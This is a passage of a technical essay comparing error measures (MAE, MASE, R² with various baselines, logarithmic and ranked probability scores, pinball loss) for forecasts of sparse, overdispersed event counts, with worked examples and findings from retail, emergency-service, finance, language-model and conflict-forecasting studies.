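MAE can even score an informed forecaster worse than an uninformed one. Suppose half of all weeks have a rate of 0.1 and half have a rate of 0.6. A forecaster who can tell them apart and gives the correct rate each week has an expected MAE of 0.42, while one who knows nothing and always forecasts 0 has an expected MAE of 0.35. The informed forecaster could match that score by reporting medians, but both medians are 0, so the forecasts would no longer show that some weeks are six times as risky as others.

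The same thing happens with real sales. SAS's *The objectives of forecasting* (2012) describes a comparison by Teunter on 5,000 items with intermittent demand. Forecasting zero in every period had a lower error than a moving average, exponential smoothing, bootstrapping and three variants of Croston's method, which was designed for such demand. A stock manager who chose the forecast with the lowest error would never reorder. *Error measures* calls the flat zero forecast "not useful" and warns against choosing methods for count data by MAE.

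Defenders of MAE can reply that zero is the correct forecast for a typical week, because the median of the coming week's count is 0. In *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, Rostami-Tabar (2026) accepts the mathematics but argues that the mistake is choosing an error measure before deciding what the forecast is for. Rostami-Tabar recommends starting from the decision, working out whether it needs the mean, the median or some other level, and only then picking the matching measure.

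Some decisions do need the median, even when it is 0. Suppose a florist sells a certain wreath at a Poisson rate of 0.5 a week and loses $20 on each one that wilts unsold and $20 on each customer turned away. Making none costs $10 a week on average, and making one costs $14.26. The zero forecast leads to the right decision here because the two losses are equal and nothing carries over to the next week. Few plans for rare events fit this example, since most people make them because a shortage would do far more harm than unused capacity, as it would for a fire service, which might have no crews at all if it staffed for its median week.

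### When the mean and median differ

The choice between mean and median matters less as counts grow, if the counts are close to Poisson. The median of a Poisson distribution is within one event of its mean. At a rate of 0.5 the median is zero, but at a rate of 200 the mean and median differ by less than half a percent. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on forecasts for products and their totals, accepts MAE where the distribution is symmetric and notes that low daily sales of single products are not symmetrically distributed.

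High counts don't bring the median close to the mean if the series is strongly overdispersed. The commentary uses a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive values, with a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. Multiplying every value by 100 gives a mean of 200 and a median of 167.8, so the median is still 16% below the mean. The same is true of counts. If the weekly rate follows the scaled gamma distribution, the counts have a mean of 200 and a median of 168. In Gneiting's simulated asset values, which are more skewed, the median is 0.455 of the mean at any level.

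The gap between the mean and median persists when the spread grows in proportion to the mean, as it does in these examples. The Quebec emergency calls are overdispersed too, but their standard deviation is only 14% of their mean. If a distribution of that width were mildly skewed, its mean and median would differ by less than two calls in 273, so a planner could use either.

### Scaled absolute error (MASE)

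Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, proposed the mean absolute scaled error (MASE) to make series of different sizes comparable. It is the absolute-error counterpart of the RMSSE used in the M5 competition, and its divisor is the MAE of a last-value forecast in the training period:

MASE = MAE ÷ [ Σ|y_t − y_{t−1}| / (m − 1) ]

The sum runs over the m training weeks from the second onwards. Hyndman and Koehler tried many measures on three real series, two of which contained zeros, and only MASE avoided infinite or undefined values on all three. MASE is infinite or undefined only if every training week has the same count, but the divisor can be tiny if almost all the counts are zero. One sale in the middle of 100 training weeks gives a divisor of 2/99, or about 0.02, so an MAE of 0.1 gives a MASE of about 5.

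Suppose the twelve weeks were the training period. The eleven absolute week-to-week changes add up to 29, so the divisor is 29/11 = 2.64. If the next twelve weeks repeated the same counts, always forecasting 0 would give a MASE of 1.50/2.64 = 0.57, and always forecasting 1.5 would give 0.73. Repeating the previous week's count would give 1.07. Its first forecast would be 5 for a week with no events, which would raise its total error from 29 to 34.

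Scaling the MAE doesn't change the order of the forecasters on a series, because each one's MAE is divided by the same number. It does change how much each series counts in an average over many series, but the median is still the best forecast within each one. The median is also the best forecast under the weighted percentage error, which divides the MAE by the mean outcome. On that measure, the zero forecast always scores 100%, and the constant 1.5 scores 128% on the twelve weeks.

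MASE may make the zero forecast more persuasive, because people usually read a value below 1 as an improvement on a simple forecast, and 0.57 looks like a large improvement. A value above 1 can make a good method look worse than a simple forecast, because the test forecasts may be for several periods ahead while the divisor always uses forecasts for one period ahead. *Error measures* cites a study of competitive methods whose MASE was 1.38 on monthly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

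Kolassa advises anyone who has to report MAE or MASE to report the bias too. The zero forecast has a bias of −1.5 events per week over the twelve weeks, equal in size to the average weekly count.

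## The case for R², and which mean it should use

An RMSE of 2.6 events per week may be excellent for one series and useless for another. Chicco et al. (2021), in *The coefficient of determination R-squared is more informative than SMAPE*, make this their main argument for R², which they recommend as the standard measure for models that predict a number, in every scientific field. MSE, RMSE and MAE can take any value from zero upwards, so a value of 0.7 could come from a very good model or a very poor one. An R² of 0.8, they argue, indicates a very good model whatever the scale of the data. In their example, one study predicts depression on a scale from 0 to 100 and another on a scale from 0 to 10. Readers would have to convert the RMSEs to compare them, but can compare the R² values directly.

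### Judging an error without knowing the spread

Emergency calls in Edmonton, Canada, are a real example of this problem. In *Statistical and Machine Learning Models for Predicting Fire and Other Emergency Events*, Sharma, Beigi-Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) forecast the weekly number of fire-service events in each neighbourhood from fixed facts about it, such as household incomes, types of housing and the number of restaurants. In the test data, neighbourhoods averaged 2.06 events per week, and the forecasts had an MAE of 0.81 and an RMSE of 2.59.

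The MAE is easy to put in context because always forecasting 0 gives an MAE equal to the mean count, which is 2.06 here. The model's MAE was 61% lower.

The RMSE is harder to judge. Its natural comparison is the standard deviation of the test counts, which is the RMSE of always forecasting their mean. Sharma and colleagues give standard deviations for separate types of event but not for the total. If the counts had followed a Poisson distribution with a mean of 2.06, their variance would also have been 2.06, and an RMSE of 2.59 would mean an R² of −2.26. With a standard deviation of 5, the same RMSE would mean an R² of 0.73. The actual R² was probably positive, because medical calls alone had a standard deviation of 3.22 per neighbourhood-week between 2016 and 2021.

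Raw errors are also hard to compare between periods of different lengths. A monthly version of the model had an MAE of 4.09 and an RMSE of 15.16, far above the weekly figures, but months also had more events, 8.88 on average. Compared with always forecasting 0, the monthly model cut the MAE by 54% and the weekly one by 61%. We would again need the missing standard deviations to make the same comparison for RMSE.

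R² has the comparison built in. If s² is the variance of the test counts, then

R² = 1 − RMSE² / s²

Because s² is the same for every forecaster on one test set, R² ranks them exactly as RMSE does, as Chicco et al. acknowledge. R² can help a reader interpret an RMSE, but any objection to squared error also applies to R².

On sparse counts, R² can be high even when most forecasts are wrong, contrary to the claim by Chicco et al. that it is high only if the model correctly predicts the majority of the outcomes. A forecaster that gets the weeks with 9 and 5 events exactly right but is one event too high in each of the other ten has a summed squared error of 10. Its R² is 1 − 10/85 = 0.88, although it was wrong in ten weeks out of twelve. A forecaster that gets those ten weeks exactly right but forecasts 0 for both busy weeks has a summed squared error of 106 and an R² of −0.25.

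An R² of 0.8 doesn't indicate the same skill on every series either. In the earlier example of quiet and busy weeks, knowing the right rate reduced the expected squared error from 2.5 to 1.5, so the best R² anyone can expect there is 0.4. If the rate were the same every week, the best would be about 0. R² allows comparison between series in different units, but one series may still be much easier to forecast than another.

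### Values below zero

Chicco et al. observe that all negative values of R² indicate a worse fit than the mean, and conclude that "nothing is lost" by treating the range from 0 to 1 as the meaningful one. But in the twelve weeks, a planner who ignored negative values would have no way to choose among the four usable forecasters, because only the test mean reaches 0 and nobody could have used it to forecast. Always forecasting 2 scores −0.04 and repeating last week's count scores −1.13. Their summed squared errors are 88 and 181, so the first is barely worse than the test mean and the second has more than twice the test mean's squared error.

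The idea that R² should lie between 0 and 1 comes from fitted regressions. A simple regression predicts a + bx, where x is a known quantity, and least squares chooses the a and b that minimize the summed squared error. Setting b = 0 and a to the mean gives the mean baseline, so the fitted line can't have a larger squared error than that baseline on the data used to fit it. R² therefore can't be negative on that data.

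Fitting such a line to the twelve weeks, with last week's count as x, gives a forecast of 1.66 − 0.14x and an R² of 0.02. The guarantee depends on the intercept a. Without the intercept, the best line is 0.10x, and its R² on the same weeks is −0.31.

R² can be negative on new data, because least squares fitted the line to different weeks. *The out-of-sample R²* (Hawinkel, Waegeman and Maere, 2023) gives the range as 0 to 1 for the data used to fit the model and minus infinity to 1 for new data.

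Some reports instead define R² as the squared correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For a linear regression with an intercept, the two definitions give the same number on the data used for fitting, which is why they share a name. On new data they can differ widely, because correlation measures only how closely the points follow a straight line, and its square can never be negative.

A positive "R²" for forecasts means little unless the reader knows whether it is a squared correlation or was calculated from squared errors. Forecasts that repeat last week's count have a correlation of −0.13 with the outcomes, so they tend slightly in the wrong direction. Their squared correlation is still positive, at 0.02, while their R² from squared errors is −1.13. Forecasts of exactly double the true count would have a squared correlation of 1, but their errors would be as large as those of always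 forecasting 0, and their R² from squared errors would be −0.32.

### Test mean or training mean

People who agree on the formula for R² still disagree about which mean belongs in the denominator. The usual choice is the test mean, which is known only after the test period ends. It also has the lowest squared error of any constant forecast, so every other constant forecast has a negative R² when measured against it.

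Replacing the test mean with another baseline changes all the scores:

| Forecaster | Summed squared error | R² against the test mean (1.5) | R² against the training mean (2.5) | R² against zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1.5 | 85 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Always 2 | 88 | −0.04 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Always 2.5 | 97 | −0.14 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Always 0 | 112 | −0.32 | −0.15 | 0 |
| Last week's count | 181 | −1.13 | −0.87 | −0.62 |

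The forecasters rank in the same order in every column, and only the zero point changes. Always forecasting 2 has an R² of −0.04 against the test mean, so it does slightly worse than that mean, but it beats the training mean, with an R² of +0.09. A manager who had been using the average of past weeks would have done better by always forecasting 2. Because no constant has a smaller squared error than the test mean, R² against the training mean is never lower than R² against the test mean.

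The blog post *R-squared as Forecast Evaluation Metric* defends the test mean while admitting that it benefits from knowledge of the future. It argues that the scale stays easy to interpret, since zero marks a forecast with no bias that gets the total for the period exactly right, and a positive value is the share of the test variance that the forecaster explains. One could add that the denominator depends only on the test outcomes, so two teams with different past records get the same score for the same forecasts.

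The post's example shows a weakness of the training mean as a baseline. It uses a well-known series of monthly airline passenger numbers, which grew strongly from year to year, with the last twelve months as the test period. The training mean is far too low for those months, so it scores −8.24 against the test mean. Repeating the figure from the same month a year earlier scores 0.54 against the test mean, but would score 0.95 against the training mean. The higher score reflects how outdated the training mean was more than how good the forecast was.

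The zero column follows the rule of a contest run by the trading firm Jane Street, which the post also describes. The contest asked for forecasts of quantities related to financial returns, for which a forecast of zero is hard to beat. For event counts, a zero baseline is usually easy to beat under squared error, and even the outdated 2.5 scores 0.13 against it.

Hawinkel and colleagues avoid future knowledge by definition. They treat R² on new data as a comparison between two forecasters, the model and the average of the n observations available for training. The error of that average on a new outcome Y has two sources, since Y differs from its expected value and so does the average, Ȳ. For independent observations with the same expected value, the expected squared error is

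Var(Y) + Var(Ȳ) = Var(Y) + Var(Y)/n = ((n + 1)/n) × Var(Y)

The definition is then

R² = 1 − (expected squared error of the model) / [((n + 1)/n) × Var(Y)]

Both the numerator and the denominator refer to new data, averaged over all possible training sets of size n. To estimate the denominator, Hawinkel and colleagues take the usual unbiased variance, which divides by n − 1, and multiply it by (n + 1)/n. They also derive a standard error for the result.

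If the twelve weeks were the training data, the unbiased variance would be 85/11 = 7.73, and multiplying by 13/12 gives 8.37. A model with an MSE of 7.5 on new weeks would then score 1 − 7.5/8.37 = 0.10. Using the plain variance of 7.08 would give −0.06 and make the training mean wrongly appear to be the better forecast. The multiplier gets closer to 1 as the record grows, and with 52 training weeks it adds only 2% to the unbiased variance.

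The (n + 1)/n factor accounts for chance error in the training mean, but not for a change in the underlying rate. If an area has become permanently quieter, the training mean will predict worse than the factor implies. Hawinkel and colleagues designed their estimator for studies with no separate test set, such as predicting the traits of crop plants from gene activity. A forecaster of weekly counts normally has a test period and can calculate the training mean's squared error there, as in the table.

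### The historical average of stock returns

Finance has used a mean known beforehand the longest. Economists have proposed dozens of variables for predicting the equity premium, the return on shares minus the short-term interest rate. In *A Comprehensive Look at The Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, Welch and Goyal (2007) tested regressions on these variables, using only the data available at each date. They compared each regression with the average premium up to that date, so the baseline gained one observation with each forecast.

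In their main test on annual data, the historical average had a lower RMSE than fifteen of the seventeen regressions. One regression that used all the standard variables together had an R², adjusted for the number of variables, of 0.14 on the data used to fit it and −1.39 on new data.

Welch and Goyal also show how much a little future knowledge can raise R². One predictor combines consumption, wealth and income, using weights that researchers had estimated from the whole period. With those weights, its adjusted R² on new data was 0.17. When Welch and Goyal estimated the weights only from data available at the time, it was −0.04. Using weights from the whole period gives the forecast an unfair advantage, whereas using the test mean gives one to the baseline.

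Campbell and Thompson (2008), in *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample*, took up the challenge with the same kind of R²:

R² = 1 − Σ(r_t − r̂_t)² / Σ(r_t − r̄_t)²

Here r_t is the return in period t, r̂_t is the regression's forecast, and r̄_t is the average of all returns up to period t − 1. They calculated the average from records going back to 1871, although many predictors had much shorter records. The longer record gives the average an advantage over the regression, but they kept it because real investors would have had it too.

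Campbell and Thompson's regressions did better once they ruled out implausible results. For example, in the early 1930s, high company earnings relative to share prices should have pointed to high returns, but a regression on the data so far had the opposite sign. They set such coefficients to zero, and also replaced negative forecasts of the equity premium with zero. With both rules, seven of the standard predictors had an R² of at least 0.02 on annual data. That is a small gain over the average, but they calculate that even smaller values would have been worth money to investors. In an earlier version of the paper, *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, they add that a variable which truly predicts returns can easily perform poorly on new data for a long time.

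Later research has mostly favoured the average. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024), in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*, retested the old variables along with 29 newer ones from 26 papers. More than a third of the new variables no longer had significant predictive power even on the data used for fitting, and half of the rest did poorly on new data. A few still worked reasonably well. In their summary, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, they write that predictive performance overall "remains disappointing".

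Sparse counts at a nearly steady rate resemble stock returns in that most of the variation is chance and the average of a long record is close to the best available forecast. An R² of 0.02 against that average may be a real achievement, and an R² of 0.5 would be a reason to check for leaked information.

### Rolling means

When the rate of events drifts, an average of the whole record becomes outdated, so forecasters often use a rolling mean of the last few weeks instead. A short window follows changes quickly but is noisy. If the rate is steady and weeks are independent, the expected squared error of the mean of the last k weeks is the variance times Hawinkel's factor, (k + 1)/k. A forecaster who knows the true rate, and nothing else about the coming week, would therefore have an R² of about 1/(k + 1) against that mean. This is 0.20 for a four-week window and 0.02 for a 52-week window.

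The last eight of the twelve weeks show the same effect. Over those weeks, a four-week rolling mean has a summed squared error of 96.9, compared with 79 for always forecasting 2. The constant forecast has an R² of 0.19 against the rolling mean and 0.00 against the mean of the eight weeks. It does not predict which weeks will be busy, so the 0.19 comes entirely from noise in the rolling mean.

*LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models, provides a larger test of rolling means. The models forecast air temperature in ten American cities, electricity load in three cities, and the prices of stocks and commodities. None of these series is a count of events. "Events" in this benchmark are dated news items, which the models received in only one of the test's two versions. For temperature and load, the models saw the previous 14 days of data and forecast the next three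 or seven. One baseline, the historical mean, averaged the same 14 days.

Tan and colleagues report MSEs for temperature and load, so dividing a model's MSE by that of the historical mean and subtracting the result from 1 gives its R² against the rolling mean. The table shows how many language models had a lower MSE than the historical mean, and the R² of Claude Opus 5, one of the strongest:

| Series and horizon | Models ahead of the mean, without news | Models ahead of the mean, with news | R² of Claude Opus 5, without news | R² of Claude Opus 5, with news |
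|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly temperature, 3 days | 4 of 11 | 6 of 11 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
| Hourly temperature, 7 days | 0 of 11 | 5 of 11 | −0.09 | 0.33 |
| Hourly load, 3 days | 4 of 12 | 4 of 12 | 0.33 | 0.48 |
| Hourly load, 7 days | 1 of 12 | 4 of 11 | 0.23 | 0.41 |
| Daily high and low temperature, 3 days | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| Daily high and low temperature, 7 days | 12 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.19 | 0.57 |
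| Daily high and low load, 3 days | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 0.32 | 0.55 |
| Daily high and low load, 7 days | 11 of 12 | 11 of 12 | 0.24 | 0.50 |

On hourly data, most of the language models did worse than a simple average when given only the numbers. Adding news improved all of Claude Opus 5's scores, especially for temperature. Some of the news items were official weather forecasts, so part of that gain may come from passing on a professional forecast.

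For daily high and low temperatures, nearly every model beat the mean even without news, partly because the mean was a weak baseline. Tan and colleagues scaled each series by its own previous 14 days, so the mean's MSE would have been not far above 1 if the level had stayed steady and days had been independent. Three days ahead, its MSE was 2.37, while repeating the latest day's high and low gave 2.15.

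Prices are a more extreme case. For stock prices three days ahead, forecasting the historical mean gave an average error of 4.87%, while repeating the last price gave 2.54%. All five language models listed for prices beat the historical mean, with or without news, but none beat the last price. An R² measured against the historical mean would therefore make all five look skilful. For weekly counts with a strong trend or season, the count from the same week of the previous year or the latest count may also be harder to beat than any average.

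### Pooling places with different averages

The choice of mean matters even more when one R² covers several places. Suppose a forecaster covers two cities for the same number of weeks. The counts follow Poisson distributions with means of 2 and 50, and in each city the forecaster's MSE is 1.5 times the variance. The expected results are:

| | Mean | Variance | MSE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small city | 2 | 2 | 3 | −0.5 |
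| Large city | 50 | 50 | 75 | −0.5 |
| Both cities pooled | 26 | 602 | 39 | 0.94 |

The pooled MSE is 39, the average of 3 and 75. The pooled variance is 602, which is the average variance within the cities (26) plus 24² = 576, because each city's mean is 24 events away from the overall mean of 26. The pooled R² is therefore 1 − 39/602 = 0.94, although in both cities the forecaster does worse than that city's mean. Almost all of the score comes from knowing that one city is larger than the other.

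Comparing each city with its own mean removes this effect. The denominator becomes 26 instead of 602, and the R² returns to 1 − 39/26 = −0.5. The large city still contributes 50 of the 52 units of variance, so this version gives very little information about the small one.

Calculating R² for each city and averaging the results gives both cities equal weight, but it works badly for sparse counts. If a district has one event in twelve weeks, the sum of squares around its mean is only 0.92. Forecasting 0.5 every week then gives an R² of −2.27, which could outweigh good scores from several other districts. If a district has no events at all, its R² is undefined.

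Hawinkel and colleagues also use pooling, but in cross-validation, where it does less harm. In cross-validation, researchers split one dataset into parts and test the model on each part in turn. Hawinkel and colleagues sum the squared errors over all the parts, then calculate a single R². Random parts of one dataset have similar means, so the differences between those means add little to the variance.

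The Edmonton neighbourhoods are more like the two cities. For medical calls, the standard deviation is 2.01 times the mean for weekly counts and 1.85 times the mean for yearly counts. Chance differences between weeks largely cancel over a year, so the yearly figure mainly reflects lasting differences between neighbourhoods. Comparing the squares of the two ratios suggests that these lasting differences make up more than four fifths of the variance in weekly counts.

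A pooled R² for Edmonton would therefore mostly measure how well a model identifies the busy neighbourhoods. The model of Sharma and colleagues can do that, but its inputs don't change over time, so it forecasts the same number for a neighbourhood every week. Within any one neighbourhood, its R² against the test mean therefore can't be above zero. Such forecasts could help a city decide where to build a fire station, but they can't show which week will need extra crews.

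## The case for scoring a probability for every possible count

RMSE, MAE and R² all score a single number per week. Many forecasting researchers think a forecast should instead give a probability for every count that might occur, including zero. Gneiting argues that forecasts in general should take this form because the future is uncertain. Kolassa (2016), in *Evaluating predictive count data distributions in retail sales forecasting*, makes the case for low counts in particular. As shops store sales in ever finer detail, the counts get lower, and a point forecast is no longer enough for planning, especially for managing stock. To keep from running out often, a shop needs to know how likely high demand is, and it can't work that out from expected demand alone.

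### Two forecasts with the same mean

Suppose two forecasters both expect 1.5 events in each of the twelve weeks. One forecasts a Poisson distribution. The other forecasts a negative binomial distribution, which describes counts whose underlying rate varies from week to week and has a second parameter for the spread. Here its variance v is 7.08, the variance of the twelve weeks. With μ = 1.5 and r = μ²/(v − μ) = 0.403, its probabilities are

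P(0) = (μ/v)^r

P(k + 1) = P(k) × (1 − μ/v) × (k + r)/(k + 1)

The two forecasts look like this:

| Events in the week | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 53% |
| 1 | 33% | 17% |
| 2 | 25% | 9% |
| 3 or 4 | 17% | 10% |
| 5 to 8 | 1.9% | 7.2% |
| 9 or more | 0.003% | 3.0% |

If both forecasters report their mean, they both report 1.5 every week and have the same RMSE, MAE and R². Yet the Poisson forecast gives a week of exactly nine events a chance of about 1 in 42,000, while the negative binomial forecast gives it about 1 in 130. An ambulance district that can handle up to four calls a week would expect to get more than that about once a year under the Poisson forecast and about five times a year under the negative binomial forecast.

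Brehmer and colleagues set out the theory for scoring whole distributions. A score is proper if no other distribution has a better expected score than the true one, and strictly proper if every other distribution has a worse expected score. The squared error of a distribution's mean is proper but not strictly proper, because every distribution with the right mean gets the same score.

### The logarithmic score

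The simplest strictly proper score depends on the probability that the forecaster gave to the count that occurred. If that probability is p_y, the logarithmic score is

LogS = −log p_y

Lower is better, and a forecaster who was certain and right scores 0. To see why honesty pays, let q_k be the true probability of k events and p_k the forecast. The expected extra penalty for reporting p instead of q is

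Σ q_k log(q_k / p_k)

where the sum runs over all counts. Because log x is never more than x − 1, the sum of q_k log(p_k / q_k) is at most Σ(p_k − q_k), which is 0. The extra penalty is the same sum with its sign reversed, so it can't be negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions agree.

With natural logarithms, the penalty for a week with no events is −log 0.223 = 1.50 for the Poisson forecast and −log 0.535 = 0.63 for the negative binomial forecast. For the week with nine events, the penalties are 10.65 and 4.88. The Poisson forecast does better in the three weeks with one or two events, but its average penalty over all twelve weeks is 2.42, compared with 1.56 for the negative binomial forecast. This comparison somewhat favors the negative binomial forecast, because its variance comes from the same twelve weeks. A real forecaster would have had to estimate both the mean and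 the variance from earlier data.

The score doesn't depend on how the forecaster spread the remaining probability. In week 9, a forecaster who gave a 1% chance to nine events and 50% to eight gets the same score as one who gave 1% to nine and 99% to zero.

A larger practical problem is that the score is infinite if the forecast gave the actual count a probability of zero. Any single-number forecast, read as a certainty, will sooner or later be wrong and get an infinite score. Very small probabilities can also dominate the average. *Forecasting Based on Surveillance Data* (2018), a text on forecasts of disease counts, notes this sensitivity to outliers. If the clerk had typed 90 instead of 9, the score for that week would have been 283 for the Poisson forecast and 25.5 for the negative binomial forecast.

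### The ranked probability score

The ranked probability score gives credit for near misses. Write F(k) for the forecast probability of at most k events. The score is

RPS = Σ [F(k) − 1(y ≤ k)]²

where the sum runs over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and 1(y ≤ k) is 1 if the outcome was at most k and 0 otherwise. Each term is the squared error of a probability for a yes-or-no question: will there be at most k events? The mean minimizes squared error, and the mean of a yes-or-no outcome is its true probability, so the forecaster does best by giving the true probability for every k. The score is therefore strictly proper as well.

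Brehmer and colleagues also give a second form, which holds whenever the distribution has a finite mean:

RPS = E|Y − y| − ½ E|Y − Y′|

Here Y and Y′ are two independent draws from the forecast distribution, and y is the actual count. The first term is the average distance between a draw and the actual count. The second subtracts half the average distance between two draws, so that a forecaster isn't penalized twice for admitting uncertainty. The result is in events per week, like the MAE.

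| | Week with 0 events | Week with 9 events | Average over the twelve weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic score, Poisson | 1.50 | 10.65 | 2.42 |
| Logarithmic score, negative binomial | 0.63 | 4.88 | 1.56 |
| Ranked probability score, Poisson | 0.84 | 6.84 | 1.38 |
| Ranked probability score, negative binomial | 0.39 | 6.58 | 1.17 |

The logarithmic score and the ranked probability score both favour the negative binomial forecast, but for different reasons. That forecast gave the week of nine events about 320 times as much probability as the Poisson forecast did, but its ranked probability score for that week is only 4% lower. Nearly all its advantage on this score comes from the seven empty weeks. So the ranked probability score is steadier than the logarithmic score, but it is a weak test of whether a forecaster gives rare busy weeks a realistic chance, which is where these two forecasts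 differed.

If the forecast is a single number f, every draw equals f. The first term is then |f − y| and the second is 0, so the ranked probability score equals the absolute error. *Evaluating Forecasts with scoringutils in R* (2022), the guide to a software package for scoring forecasts, describes the score as a generalization of absolute error to probabilistic forecasts.

This again favors the median, so always forecasting 0 scores best among the five simple forecasters, at 1.50. Both distributions score better than that, even though neither contains any information about which weeks will be busy, only because they represent how uncertain the count is.

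### Quantiles in the M5 competition

The M5 competition also had a track for uncertainty. Ziel (2021), in *M5 Competition Uncertainty*, describes the task. Instead of a full distribution, teams gave nine quantiles for each series and day. A quantile at level p is a value that sales should stay at or below with probability p, and the nine levels ran from 0.5% to 99.5%. The organisers scored each quantile with the pinball loss. For a quantile forecast f and an outcome y, this is

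p × (y − f) if y is at least f, and (1 − p) × (f − y) otherwise

At p = 0.5, the pinball loss is half the absolute error. At p = 0.975, each event above the forecast adds 39 times as much to the loss as each event below it. In the example, the 97.5% quantile is 4 for the Poisson forecast and 9 for the negative binomial forecast, and their average losses at that level over the twelve weeks are 0.56 and 0.19. The average pinball loss over evenly spaced levels approaches half the ranked probability score as the number of levels increases.

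Ziel found that nearly all the series for single products in single stores were clearly overdispersed. Poisson distributions fitted to them had far fewer zeros than the data, but negative binomial distributions came much closer. Ziel objects that most popular machine-learning tools adjust only one parameter of a distribution, usually its centre, so they must treat the spread as fixed or tie it to the mean.

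Ziel fitted seven count distributions, letting their parameters, including those for spread, depend on recent sales, the weekday, the product and the store. The best, the negative binomial, had a pinball loss about 8% lower than that of ARIMA, a standard time-series method and the strongest of the organisers' benchmarks. Choosing the best-fitting distribution for each group of similar products increased the reduction to more than 10%, close to the 12% that the best teams achieved at this level.

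Surprisingly, the Poisson model did nearly as well as the negative binomial one, probably because its rate could change from day to day. Much of the overdispersion in a long sales record comes from changes in the rate, so forecasting those changes leaves less overdispersion to explain.

Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objected that the benchmarks calculated quantiles as a mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, as if sales were normally distributed. For the twelve weeks, that method gives a 95% range from −3.7 to 6.7 events. The lower end is impossible, and the range excludes the week with nine events. The negative binomial forecast gives a range from 0 to 9.

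Kolassa therefore reran the analysis with benchmarks designed for counts. For single products in single stores, a fitted Poisson distribution had a scaled pinball loss of 0.360, and a negative binomial distribution with extra zeros had 0.312. The best of these benchmarks, at 0.310, used the quantiles of past sales on the same weekday. To Kolassa's surprise, ARIMA still seemed to do better than all of them, even though it assumes a normal distribution. Following recent changes in sales may matter more than choosing a distribution limited to whole numbers. A model can do both, as Ziel's did.

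### Conflict deaths in the VIEWS challenge

Deaths in armed conflict are an extreme case of sparse, overdispersed counts. *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge* (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest to forecast them, organised by the conflict early-warning project VIEWS. An earlier VIEWS competition used point forecasts of the change in deaths, and a forecast of no change beat most entries on common measures. Hegre and colleagues argue that point forecasts are least informative in places with little violence so far, where warnings are most useful, because the forecasts for those places cluster around zero.

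Thirteen teams submitted 24 sets of forecasts for the new challenge. They forecast monthly deaths for every country, for squares about 55 km wide in Africa and the Middle East, or for both. About 87% of the country-months and 99% of the square-months in the historical data had no deaths. Each forecast was a set of draws from a distribution, usually 1,000. Teams forecast each year from 2018 to 2023 using data that ended the previous October. They also forecast the twelve months from July 2024, which had not yet happened.

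The main score was the ranked probability score, calculated using its continuous version, which gives the same result for whole-number counts. The second was a logarithmic score. To avoid infinite penalties, the organisers grouped the counts into eleven ranges, such as 0, 1–2 and 3–5, and added one artificial draw to each range. The third score assessed whether 90% prediction intervals were narrow and reliable.

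The organisers' own benchmarks were very simple. These are their average scores for countries over the six test years:

| Benchmark | Ranked probability score | Grouped logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 56.84 | 1.59 |
| Latest known month, with Poisson spread | 158.16 | 1.14 |
| The country's latest twelve known months | 49.36 | 0.65 |
| Random months from any country in the past 20 years | 56.17 | 1.14 |

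Of the four benchmarks, the one that treated a country's last twelve monthly counts as equally likely did best on both scores. The forecast based on the latest month did badly on the ranked probability score mainly because of 2023, when it scored 679 and the zero forecast 54. For that year it carried the counts of October 2022 forward for twelve months, with only a narrow Poisson spread around them. The grouped logarithmic score limits the penalty for any one forecast, so the latest-month forecast did better than the zero forecast on that score.

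A forecast of zero was much harder to beat for the small squares. Its average ranked probability score was 0.45, and none of the other benchmarks was clearly better. *Forests of Uncertaint(r)ees* (Mittermaier, Bohne and colleagues, 2025) describes the entry that ranked first at this level for the months from July 2024. The model estimates the chance that a square has any deaths, then a probability distribution for how many if it does.

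In their results, whether the zero forecast beats the main model depends on the score. In 2018, the zero forecast had an MAE of 0.144, against 0.149 for the model reduced to its most probable count. The ranked probability score of a single-number forecast equals its MAE, so the zero forecast stayed at 0.144 on that score, while the model's full distribution scored 0.130. Over the six test years, the zero forecast had the lower MAE in three, but the model had the lower ranked probability score in all six.

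The gains are small in absolute terms, since nearly every square is empty nearly every month. The model's yearly scores also have a correlation of 0.99998 with the total number of deaths, so differences between years are a poor measure of skill. When Mittermaier and colleagues looked at individual countries, their model had the best average rank on the ranked probability score among countries and years with any deaths. Across all countries it came fifth of six, because it always gives violence a small probability and so scores slightly worse than the zero forecast wherever none occurs.

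### When users need a single number

Many people who use forecasts can't use a distribution. A depot manager, for example, has to enter a single number of shifts in the rota. Gneiting prefers distributions but accepts that decisions, markets, reporting rules, ease of communication and tradition often call for one number.

That is a good reason to publish a number, but a weaker reason to forecast only that number. Users can calculate whichever number they need from a distribution, whether it is the mean for a budget, the median for a typical week or the 97.5% quantile for a reserve. They can't recover the distribution from a single number, because 1.5 could be the mean of either distribution in the example.

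A more serious doubt is whether better distributions change what people do. Kolassa's commentary on the M5 competition gives the example of a shop with an empty shelf that sells three units in a week. A forecast of four is better than one of six, but if the product comes in packs of eight, the shop orders one pack either way. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 could be ordered singly, and 381 came in packs of twelve. The same reasoning would apply to an ambulance service that can add only whole crews.

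Readers are also limited to scoring what forecasters publish, and forecasters sometimes leave out a distribution they had. Somaraj, Chougale and colleagues (2026), in *Count data modeling and forecasting of malaria incidence using generalized time series*, forecast monthly malaria cases in Mumbai. They rejected the Poisson distribution because of overdispersion, chose a negative binomial model and simulated many possible futures from it. They then reduced the simulations to one number per month and judged it by RMSE and percentage error. The reduction kept a few runaway simulations from distorting the forecast, but RMSE and percentage error can't show whether the model's spread was right.

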